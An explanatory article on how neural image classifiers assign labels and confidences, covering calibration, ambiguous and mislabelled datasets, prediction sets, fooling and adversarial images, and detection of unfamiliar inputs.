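# How neural networks misread ambiguous and adversarial images, and how to test for it

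## How an image classifier produces a label and a confidence

Image classification assigns an image to one of a list of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks now do nearly all image classification, and similar networks process the images in systems that describe pictures in sentences. They are accurate on most photographs, but a network may give a probability of 0.99 to a label that no person would consider. A label or description that the image does not support is a misreading. A network may repeat a misreading across images that share a feature, in which case the misreading is systematic. Part of the explanation is the arithmetic that turns an image into a label, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

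### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of a cat, 32 pixels wide and 32 high, can be stored as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. CIFAR-10, one of the two standard datasets in this field, stores its images this way. According to Alex Krizhevsky, who made it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, it contains 60,000 images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They are divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

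A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple fixed function to the results. Training adjusts the weights. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the widely used ResNet family, includes a small network for CIFAR-10 with 20 layers and about 270,000 weights. Its first seven layers produce 16 numbers for every position on a 32 × 32 grid. The next six produce 32 numbers per position on a coarser 16 × 16 grid, and six more produce 64 per position on an 8 × 8 grid. The network then averages over all positions, which leaves 64 numbers for the whole image. The last layer computes ten weighted sums of these, one for each class, called logits or raw scores. This network misclassifies 8.75% of the test images.

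A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose, for simplicity, that the classifier has only three labels and gives the cat photograph logits of 4, 1 and 0.

| Label | Logit | *e* to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
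| cat | 4 | 54.60 | 0.936 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.047 |
| frog | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 |

Rounded to two decimal places, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The classifier returns the label with the largest logit, "cat", and its confidence is the probability of that label, 0.94. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines confidence this way. Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the label is right. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, labels with a confidence of 0.94 are right 94 times in 100.

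The three probabilities must sum to one, and they depend only on the differences between the logits. Subtracting 10 from each logit gives −6, −9 and −10, but the output for "cat" is still 0.94. So if a photograph of a teapot lowers all three logits by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) makes the hidden assumption explicit in its formula, where softmax gives the probability of a class given that the image belongs to one of the known classes, with no output for "none of these".

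Krizhevsky defines the CIFAR-10 class "automobile" to include sedans and SUVs, and "truck" to include only big trucks. Pickup trucks belong to neither. A CIFAR-10 classifier given a photograph of a pickup must still divide all its probability among ten classes, none of them correct. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) includes a real example from a larger classifier, which labelled a photograph of rocks "baseball".

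A classifier's output can partly represent that an image could be either of two animals, because the probability can be split between them. For example, logits of 4, 4 and 0 for cat, dog and a third class give probabilities of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. But anyone who reads only the label sees just one of the two animals, and which one depends on a trivial difference in the scores. The split is also hard to interpret, because the same numbers can come from a photograph of a cat and a dog together, a blurred animal that might be either, or an object unlike anything in the training set.

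The decision boundary is the set of images whose two largest logits are equal. Here it separates images labelled "cat" from images labelled "dog", and confidence on the boundary cannot exceed 0.5. In the worked example, "cat" leads by 3, and any change to the pixels that removes this lead changes the label. With two labels, a lead of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Confidence therefore measures the lead in logits, not how much the pixels would have to change to remove it, so an image with a confidence of 0.99 can lie very close to the boundary.

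### What training rewards

Most classifiers learn from images that each carry one label. A loss function measures how far the classifier's output is from that label, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, which for a single label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that label. In the example above, the loss is −ln 0.936, or 0.066, if the label is "cat", and 3.07 if it is "dog".

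*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit as the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the given label and 0 for the rest. For the cat photograph, the gradients are −0.064 for "cat", +0.047 for "dog" and +0.017 for "frog". Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so it raises the "cat" logit and lowers the other two, although the label is already right. The gradients shrink as the "cat" logit's lead grows but never reach zero, because softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only for an infinite lead. Raising the "cat" logit from 4 to 8 cuts the loss from 0.066 to 0.0012 by increasing the confidence, while the label stays the same.

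Guo and colleagues connect this with the overconfidence of large networks. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further mainly by becoming more confident. When they trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes, its cross-entropy on test images rose late in training while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who chose a version by accuracy alone would therefore pick the more overconfident one.

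Cross-entropy is only part of the cause of overconfidence. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that its expected value is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities. If a training set contained 100 copies of the same blurry image, 60 labeled "cat" and 40 labeled "dog", the best possible output would be 0.6 and 0.4. But real datasets generally give each image only one label, and a large network has enough weights to fit every image separately. The loss then doesn't reflect that a second annotator might have chosen a different label.

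The obvious remedy is to train on the annotator distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022) found that a model trained on single labels had an average confidence far above its accuracy. Training on distributions made overconfidence less likely but sometimes made confidence too low. Label smoothing, a method from the Inception paper, needs only one label per image. It takes a fixed share of the target, usually 0.1, and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With three labels, the targets become 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033, and the ideal lead is about 3.3 instead of infinity. On ImageNet, the larger of the two standard datasets, this improved accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. But smoothing treats a clear cat and a doubtful one the same way, so it limits confidence without helping the network learn which images are doubtful.

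### Datasets and types of model

The full ImageNet dataset has over 14 million photographs, but most papers use a subset made for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The classes cover a wide range of objects and animals, including 120 dog breeds. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and each has one label.

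To obtain those labels, the organisers showed paid online workers a set of candidate images and the definition of one class, and asked whether each image contained it. If a convincing majority said yes, the image went into the dataset under that class. The workers didn't have to say what else was in the image, or whether another class described it better. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, allowing any number of labels per image. They found more than one valid label for 37.9% of the images and none for 4.3%. By their counts, the original label was missing from the new set for roughly 14% of the images. That is a much higher rate than five in 1,500, though stricter class definitions and near-duplicate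 classes, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop", may account for some of it.

The ResNet described above is a convolutional network. Its layers slide small filters, mostly 3 × 3, across the image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) splits an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as the transformers behind modern language models process words. This design builds in fewer assumptions about images than convolutional networks do. According to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of the same size, but matched or beat the best convolutional networks after training on larger datasets.

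CLIP, a model from OpenAI, classifies images using labels that the user supplies. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One network converts the image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for the text. Training makes the two lists similar for true pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. To classify an image, the user turns each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a cat." CLIP measures the similarity between the image and each sentence, multiplies the results by a scale factor and applies softmax. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training images.

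CLIP shares the limits of softmax. Its probabilities cover only the sentences it is given, so it labels a photograph of rocks as an animal if the only choices are ten animal names. Small differences in similarity can also have a large effect on the probabilities. Radford and colleagues let the scale factor rise as high as 100, and at that value a lead of 0.03 in similarity becomes a lead of 3 in logits, the same as in the cat example. The wording of the sentences also affects the result. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Replacing bare class names with the sentence template raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

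Vision-language models such as GPT-4o take an image and a question and reply in text. They can answer "none of these" or "a cat, or possibly a small dog", which a classifier cannot. But they apply softmax to the next piece of text rather than to a list of labels, so a written answer does not come with a ready-made confidence. Scoring them as classifiers requires matching each reply to a label. Kisel and colleagues put all 1,000 class names in the prompt and matched any answer that wasn't on the list to the nearest name. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 76.4% against the original ImageNet labels and 82.4% against the corrected ones. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90% on both, so errors in the original labels accounted for nearly half of the apparent gap between the two models.

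### Ambiguous, misleading and adversarial images

When a network's confident label differs from the one in the test set, the cause may be the image, the training data or deliberate tampering. A single error rate combines errors from all three causes, though they require different tests and remedies.

An image is ambiguous if careful people give it more than one defensible label. One ImageNet photograph has the official label "sunglasses", but the annotators who worked with Kisel and colleagues also accepted "T-shirt" and "bubble". A network that answers "bubble" is marked wrong on the original test even though it has not misread the image. GPT-4o did misread it, as "scuba diver", and three other networks, including EVA-02, misread it as "snorkel". The annotators accepted neither label. A test with one official answer per image cannot distinguish these misreadings from defensible answers such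 as "bubble".

Other images are unaltered and clear to a person, but contain something unfamiliar or misleading. The rocks labelled "baseball" are an unfamiliar subject. As an example of a misleading one, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, collected photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird in sight, which four different ImageNet networks all labelled "hummingbird". A feeder is visible in 15% of the training images for that class, and part of one in another 15%. Even bees sitting on a feeder were labelled "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a "bee" class. The researchers selected photographs on which all four networks agreed, so the result shows that such images exist but not how common they are. Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the test set contains hardly any feeders without birds. *SpurLens* (2025) searched for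 misleading features in five vision-language models, and the strongest it found for "hummingbird" in one of them, LLaVA 1.6, was also a feeder.

Adversarial examples are images that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, to make a network misread them. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of a hammerhead shark with nearly invisible changes to its pixels, which a network labelled "scuba diver" although a person can still plainly see a shark. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered the CIFAR-10 test images with a fast, simple method. A convolutional network got 87% of them wrong and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs doesn't predict these errors, because an attacker looks for the changes that the network handles worst.

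## Images with more than one defensible label

A 32 × 32 photograph of a small brown animal may not contain enough detail to show whether it is a cat or a dog. A sharper photograph would settle that, but other images are ambiguous at any resolution. An image may contain several objects, such as a hammer, a screwdriver and a power drill. A category may have no clear boundary, or two dermatologists may diagnose the same rash differently. Some drawings, such as the one that people see as either a duck or a rabbit, are ambiguous by design. Most datasets keep only the label that most annotators chose, so they don't show which images were ambiguous.

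### Low resolution

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured how much people disagree about the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They recruited 2,571 people online, and each sorted 200 images into the ten classes. Every 20 trials included an obvious image as an attention check, and the researchers dropped 14 people who failed too many. The remaining 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image, make up the dataset now known as CIFAR-10H. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly for its low resolution, because people agree so often about sharp photographs from clearly separate classes that 50 answers per image would show little variation.

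Even at this resolution, people agree about most of the images. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a doubtful one, an image whose votes are spread over cat, dog and bird. The paper's calibration results imply that, on average, at least nine in ten annotators chose the same label as a good network. The annotators worked fast, though, so some of the remaining disagreement is probably due to carelessness rather than ambiguity.

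### Several objects and overlapping classes

ImageNet's photographs are sharper, but its list of 1,000 classes creates other ambiguities. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) includes a photograph labeled "hammer" that also shows a screwdriver, a power drill and a carpenter's kit, all of them ImageNet classes. Some pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are duplicates in practice. Other labels are simply wrong, such as "passenger car" for a school bus.

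Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the predictions of several networks to propose labels. If all the networks agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without asking anyone. For the other images, five online raters judged up to eight proposed labels at once. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left 3,163 images with no label. Under the new scoring, a prediction is correct if it matches any accepted label, and several networks from 2020 scored higher than the original labels did.

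They found that two of the networks had learned which of several correct labels the dataset tended to record. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that picked one of the accepted labels at random would match the original label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time, but the two networks matched it 71.1% of the time. Part of the progress on the original test therefore came from predicting biases in the labelling process.

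By 2022 the best networks made so few errors that experts could check all of them by hand. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by a large vision transformer on 20,000 validation images. Earlier experts had already allowed several labels for these images. The paper's title comes from an unbaked bagel labelled "dough", which the network called "bagel". The reviewers accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car only after they recognised a bridge in the background and looked up what taxis in that city look like. They concluded that 298 of the predictions (44%) were correct or unclear, or that the original label was wrong.

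The other 378 were real mistakes. In most, the network had confused similar classes, such as two dog breeds. The panel rated 40.7% of the 378 as major, meaning obviously wrong to someone who knows the class definitions. In one, the network labeled some pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". The review raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The panel looked only at predictions that had counted as wrong, so it could hardly have lowered the score.

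*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest and most thorough relabelling, in which seven trained annotators covered the whole validation set. They found more than one valid label for 33.3% of the images and none for 3.8%, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Earlier relabellings had found several labels on only 11% to 22% of images. The share depends on how hard the annotators look. In this study, they at first marked every object they could find, including a sock a few dozen pixels wide that was recognisable only from context. They later marked only objects that stand out at first viewing.

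The new labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02 stayed at 91%. The partial relabelling by Kisel and colleagues showed the same pattern. On images whose only valid label differs from the original one, GPT-5.4 did better than EVA-02, with 46% right compared with 36%. This fits the finding about desktop computers, since a network trained on ImageNet can learn the dataset's labelling errors as well as its labelling habits.

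### Calibration error and temperature scaling

Accepting several labels makes the scoring of answers fairer, but it doesn't settle what confidence a network should have in an ambiguous image. The usual standard is calibration, which in symbols requires that

P(predicted label = correct label | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this standard. The tester sorts the test images into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

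ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of images in bin *k* and *n* is the total. Suppose the network has an average confidence of 0.95 on 600 of 1,000 images and gets 90% of them right, and has an average confidence of 0.70 on the other 400 and gets 68% right. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038, or 3.8%.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in their 2017 paper on overconfidence, is the standard repair. It divides every logit by the same number *T*, the temperature, before softmax:

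pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The cat photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0 had a confidence of 0.94. With *T* = 2 the confidence falls to 0.74, and with *T* = 0.62 it rises to 0.99. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the label and the accuracy stay the same. To choose *T*, the developer finds the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on a calibration set, which is a group of labelled images that the network did not train on.

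### What happens when the calibration labels are votes

Tao and colleagues built a toy example to show how this procedure can fail. Their data are three clusters of points on a plane. Annotators agree about the two outer clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose label A and 30% choose label B, so the voted label is always A. The researchers used voted labels both to train a small network and to fit the temperature. Temperature scaling lowered ECE against the voted labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but ECE against labels drawn at random from the annotator distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

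The problem comes from fitting the temperature to voted labels. Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to A. For a point in the middle cluster, the loss on the voted label is −ln *p*, which keeps falling until *p* reaches 1. The loss averaged over the annotators is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. Fitting to the votes therefore pushes confidence up even though 30% of annotators disagree, and the fitted temperature was indeed 0.62. If A leads B by 2 in logits, the confidence is 0.88, already 0.18 too high. Dividing the logits by 0.62 increases the lead to 3.2 and the confidence to 0.96, which is 0.26 too high. Lowering the confidence to 0.7 would take a temperature of about 2.4.

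If the three clusters are equally large, complete confidence in the middle one adds a third of 0.3, or 10%, to the ECE, which is close to the measured 9.64%. Two other common calibration methods, Platt scaling and histogram binning, gave ECEs of 9.70% and 9.65%.

The effect is milder with real networks. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, the best temperature was 2.03 when fitted to the votes and 3.18 when fitted to the annotator distribution. Both temperatures reduce confidence, so scaling on votes helped a little, but much less than scaling on the annotator distribution would have. Scaling on votes also reduced the error in all the other tests that Tao and colleagues ran on image networks. The table gives ECE against the annotator distribution, in percent, for two networks on CIFAR-10H and two on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images covering eight conditions.

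| Method | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H, vision transformer | Skin images, EfficientNet | Skin images, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 4.97 | 4.99 | 25.87 | 21.28 |
| Temperature scaling on voted labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 18.72 | 17.04 |
| Temperature scaling on annotator distributions | 1.51 | 0.85 | 9.76 | 7.10 |
| Temperature scaling on one random annotation per image | 1.45 | 0.81 | 10.09 | 7.47 |
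| Temperature scaling on smoothed votes | 1.57 | 2.37 | 9.34 | 15.49 |
| Dirichlet calibration on annotator distributions | 1.25 | 0.72 | 8.35 | 6.32 |

The simplest remedy is to fit temperature scaling to the annotator distributions instead of the majority-vote labels. Using one randomly chosen annotation per image works about as well, because temperature scaling fits only one number and the random choices average out over thousands of images. A developer therefore doesn't need 50 opinions on each image, as long as the single label comes from an individual annotator rather than a vote.

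If only the voted labels are available, the developer can smooth them. Tao and colleagues calculated how much probability the network assigned, on average, to labels other than the voted one, and spread that amount evenly over all the labels. This assumes that the network's uncertainty reflects people's uncertainty reasonably well, and it barely helped the vision transformer on skin images. Label smoothing usually spreads a fixed 10% instead, and in a separate comparison on CIFAR-10H this raised the ResNet-50's error from 3.90% to 7.44%.

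Dirichlet calibration adjusts each logit using all the others, so it can learn which classes people confuse. It gave the lowest errors in the table, but this added flexibility doesn't help if the target is wrong. On voted labels, it did slightly worse than temperature scaling (4.46% against 4.29% for the ResNet-50).

The skin results are weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10H ones because no dermatologist labelled those images for the experiment. Instead, the researchers simulated nine annotators per image, using a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions, with an average agreement of 75%. An obvious melanoma therefore gets as much simulated disagreement as a doubtful one. This may favour Dirichlet calibration, which can correct for confusion between classes but has no direct information about which images people find difficult.

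### The objection that calibration error is ill-defined

ECE compares confidence with accuracy, and accuracy requires a correct label. Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 that the measure is ill-defined when annotators genuinely disagree, because no single label can serve as the reference. In the toy example, a network that reproduced the annotators' 70/30 split exactly would have a confidence of 0.7 in the middle cluster, but its label would match the majority vote every time. Measured against that vote, this ideal network would be underconfident by 30 percentage points.

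Tao and colleagues accept the criticism but keep ECE, changing how the "correct" label is chosen. They draw it at random from the annotator distribution, repeat this 100 times and average the results. A confidence of 0.7 then means that a randomly chosen annotator would agree with the predicted label 70% of the time. This makes the measure well defined and close to the experience of a user who asks one expert for an opinion.

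ECE against the annotators is useful for detecting overconfidence, but a low value doesn't show that a network can distinguish ambiguous images from clear ones. Suppose that every annotator calls the first half of a set of images "cat", but only 60% do so for the second half. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 on every image has an ECE of zero, although it is wrong by 0.2 each time. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) rejects ECE for images on which annotators disagree, partly because ECE considers only the top label. Tao and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the squared distance between the network's probabilities and the annotator distribution, where lower is better. The two measures can rank methods differently. One of their methods, which adjusts only the top label's confidence,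 reached the lowest ECE for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, 0.72%, but its Brier score of 0.115 was slightly worse than the 0.112 of temperature scaling on votes.

### Comparing human and model uncertainty

Networks trained on single labels do not become uncertain about the same images as people. Peterson and colleagues took eight convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, trained them further on 9,000 of the test images at a time, and tested them on the rest. For one network, DenseNet, the cross-entropy against the distributions of labels people gave was 0.59 after further training on the official labels and 0.32 after further training on the human distributions. Training with the same averaged human distribution for every image in a class gave 0.39. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning which classes people confuse, and a smaller part came from learning which images they are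 unsure about.

Collecting many opinions can also correct a wrong label, which makes such gains hard to interpret. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues asked 480 people whether an image showed each of the ten digits, with "yes", "no" or "unsure" as the possible answers. About six people judged each image. Some images were handwritten digits, and others were generated blends of two digits, labelled by a neural network. The majority disagreed with the supplied label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and about 33% of the blends.

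They then trained small networks on the supplied labels, the new voted labels and the new annotator distributions. On generated digits that people disagreed about, switching from the supplied labels to the new votes raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the network. Switching from votes to distributions added another 4.4 to 6.3 points, so the distributions helped beyond correcting label errors.

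The effect on uncertainty was larger. For one network, the correlation between its confidence in a generated digit and the share of people unsure about that digit was −0.10 after training on the supplied labels, −0.38 with votes and −0.72 with distributions. A value of −1 would mean that confidence always fell as human doubt rose. These correlations come from the training images, so they partly reflect how well the network reproduced its targets. But the networks also matched people better on test images that divided them. In the best of the three networks, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 1.61 with the supplied labels to 0.91 with votes and 0.48 with distributions. These were small networks reading digits, and larger networks may behave differently on ordinary photographs.

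### Prediction sets

A classifier can return a set of labels instead of one label with a confidence. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the correct label at a rate the user chooses, called the coverage. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. The developer takes *n* calibration images and records the probability the classifier gave to each image's correct label. For a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋-th smallest of these probabilities, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 99 images and a coverage of 90%, α is 0.1 and the threshold is the tenth smallest probability. The set for a new image contains every label whose probability is at least the threshold.

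The cat photograph has probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so a threshold of 0.04 gives it the set {cat, dog}. The guarantee holds for any classifier, provided the new images come from the same source as the calibration images, though a poor classifier will produce large sets.

The guarantee also covers only the kind of label used for calibration, so votes cause the same problem here as in temperature scaling. Stutz and colleagues tested this on 1,949 skin cases with 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought plausible in each case. The researchers gave a first choice a weight of 1, a second choice a weight of ½, and so on, then converted the weights into shares. When they calibrated on the top condition alone, aiming for 73% coverage, the sets contained that condition about 73% of the time but covered only 62% of the dermatologists' total weight.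 One set left out melanoma, although dermatologists had listed it.

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws several labels for each calibration case from the dermatologists' shares and computes the threshold from all of them. With ten draws per case, average coverage of the shares rose to the intended 73%, and the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. With several draws, however, the proven guarantee is only 1 − 2α, or 46% here. A single draw per case keeps the full guarantee, but coverage then depends more on which labels happen to be drawn. Either way, coverage is an average over patients, so the set for a difficult case can still omit a condition that some of the dermatologists consider plausible.

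## High confidence on meaningless or unfamiliar images

Classifiers give confident labels to patterns that people find meaningless, and to objects outside the categories they were trained to recognise.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, hoped to evolve recognisable pictures of objects using a network's confidence as a guide. Instead they got patterns that people could not recognise but that networks labelled with near-certainty. They called these fooling images. Unlike an adversarial example, which starts from a photograph of something else, a fooling image need not start from a photograph.

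Their algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, alters it at random and runs it through the network. If the altered image gets a higher probability for some class than that class's stored image, it replaces the stored image. The researchers represented images in two ways. In the first, each image began as random noise and the algorithm altered its pixels individually. In the second, a small formula-like network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

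Both the noise and the regular patterns quickly reached a median confidence of 99.99% on a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, was harder to fool with noise. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.1% after only 5,000 rounds, about the same as the network's confidence on natural images.

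Many of the patterns contained a fragment of the object. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the network's confidence slightly, so the extra copies had raised it, even when no real object would have so many. This fits the researchers' explanation that a classifier needs only features that separate one class from the others, so it can assign images to a class even when they are very different from photographs of that class. Different networks share some of these features. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance.

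*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments on newer networks and added a simpler method. The method starts with a black image and changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, keeping the change only if it raises the probability of the target class. The table gives the median confidence, in percent, over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Method | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
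|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, original settings | 90.8 | 51.6 | 79.5 |
| Evolved noise, original settings | 25.9 | 28.7 | 95.1 |
| Evolved noise, longer search | 99.9 | 79.5 | 99.5 |
| Scattered pixels on black | 96.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |

The scattered-pixel method changed only about 1% to 4% of the pixels. The vision transformer, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool with noise or scattered pixels. However, the search did not reach high confidence for every class, which is not visible in the medians. With scattered pixels, ResNet-50's mean confidence was 79.5%.

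Fooling images also exist for CLIP, which compares images with sentences. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) produced images that each scored highly as matches for many unrelated sentences.

One defence is to add a "fooling image" class and retrain the network. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with an ImageNet network, its median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator into the new class, so it had partly learned the generator's style. On MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining didn't help. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network. For ResNet-50, this cut the median confidence for evolved noise from 79.5% to 2.6%, but images of scattered pixels still reached 99.7% when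 the search ran for three times as many steps.

### Why confidence can approach 1 far from the training data

Fooling images come from a deliberate search. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for many networks, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number also produces high confidence. Their theorem covers networks, including standard ResNets, whose layers compute weighted sums and apply the ReLU function, max(0, *t*), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

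The proof begins with the fact that each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. As long as none of them switches, the whole network computes only weighted sums, and the logit for class *k* is

zₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ,

where x is the list of pixel values, vₖ a list of weights and aₖ a constant. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into regions, each with its own weights and constants. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.

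If we multiply every value in x by a number α and let α grow, the input moves along a straight line away from zero. It cannot leave a convex region and later return, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the top class leads another class *j* by

α (v_top − vⱼ) · x + (a_top − aⱼ).

The second term is constant, while the first grows in proportion to α as long as the two classes' logits grow at different rates. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in a region, so equal rates occur only for a negligible set of directions. Since the top class's lead over every other class grows without limit, its softmax probability approaches 1.

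A network with two pixels and two classes shows the effect. Let the pixel values be *p* and *q*, with "cat" and "dog" logits of

z_cat = max(0, p + q) and z_dog = max(0, 3 − 2p − 2q).

The starting image has both pixels at 0.5.

| Multiplier α | Each pixel | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit | Confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
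| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.99995 |

At a multiplier of 1.5, the second ReLU switches off and the input enters its last region. From there, the lead equals the multiplier. Temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides all logits by a constant, only increases the multiplier needed to reach the same confidence.

The last two rows aren't valid images because their values fall outside the normal pixel range of 0 to 1. At the brightest valid image, confidence is only 0.88, so the theorem doesn't prove that any real image gets high confidence. It also doesn't cover vision transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear, so it cannot explain the transformer results above.

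Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range, which left nearly nine in ten values in a typical image at the maximum, making it mostly white. Confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of these images. So it was easy to get a confident label for a meaningless but valid image, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

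Changing the architecture can remove the effect. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability dominates the others far from the training data. The guarantee may not cover a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, which may lie close to the training images.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an image belongs to none of the known classes. A detector gives each image a score, and the system does not label images that score below a threshold. The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, is the largest softmax probability. This score stays the same when every logit shifts by the same amount, so the earlier cat photograph and a teapot image whose logits are all 10 lower than the cat's get the same score.

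Energy scores keep this information. In its simplest form, the score is the negative of a quantity called the energy:

S(x) = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The cat scores 4.07 and the teapot −5.93, so a threshold between them separates the two. But the energy score still fails on distant inputs. In the two-pixel example, the score rises from 1.7 to 10 as the multiplier goes from 1 to 10, which makes the input look more familiar. Other detectors use the network's internal features, for example by measuring how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

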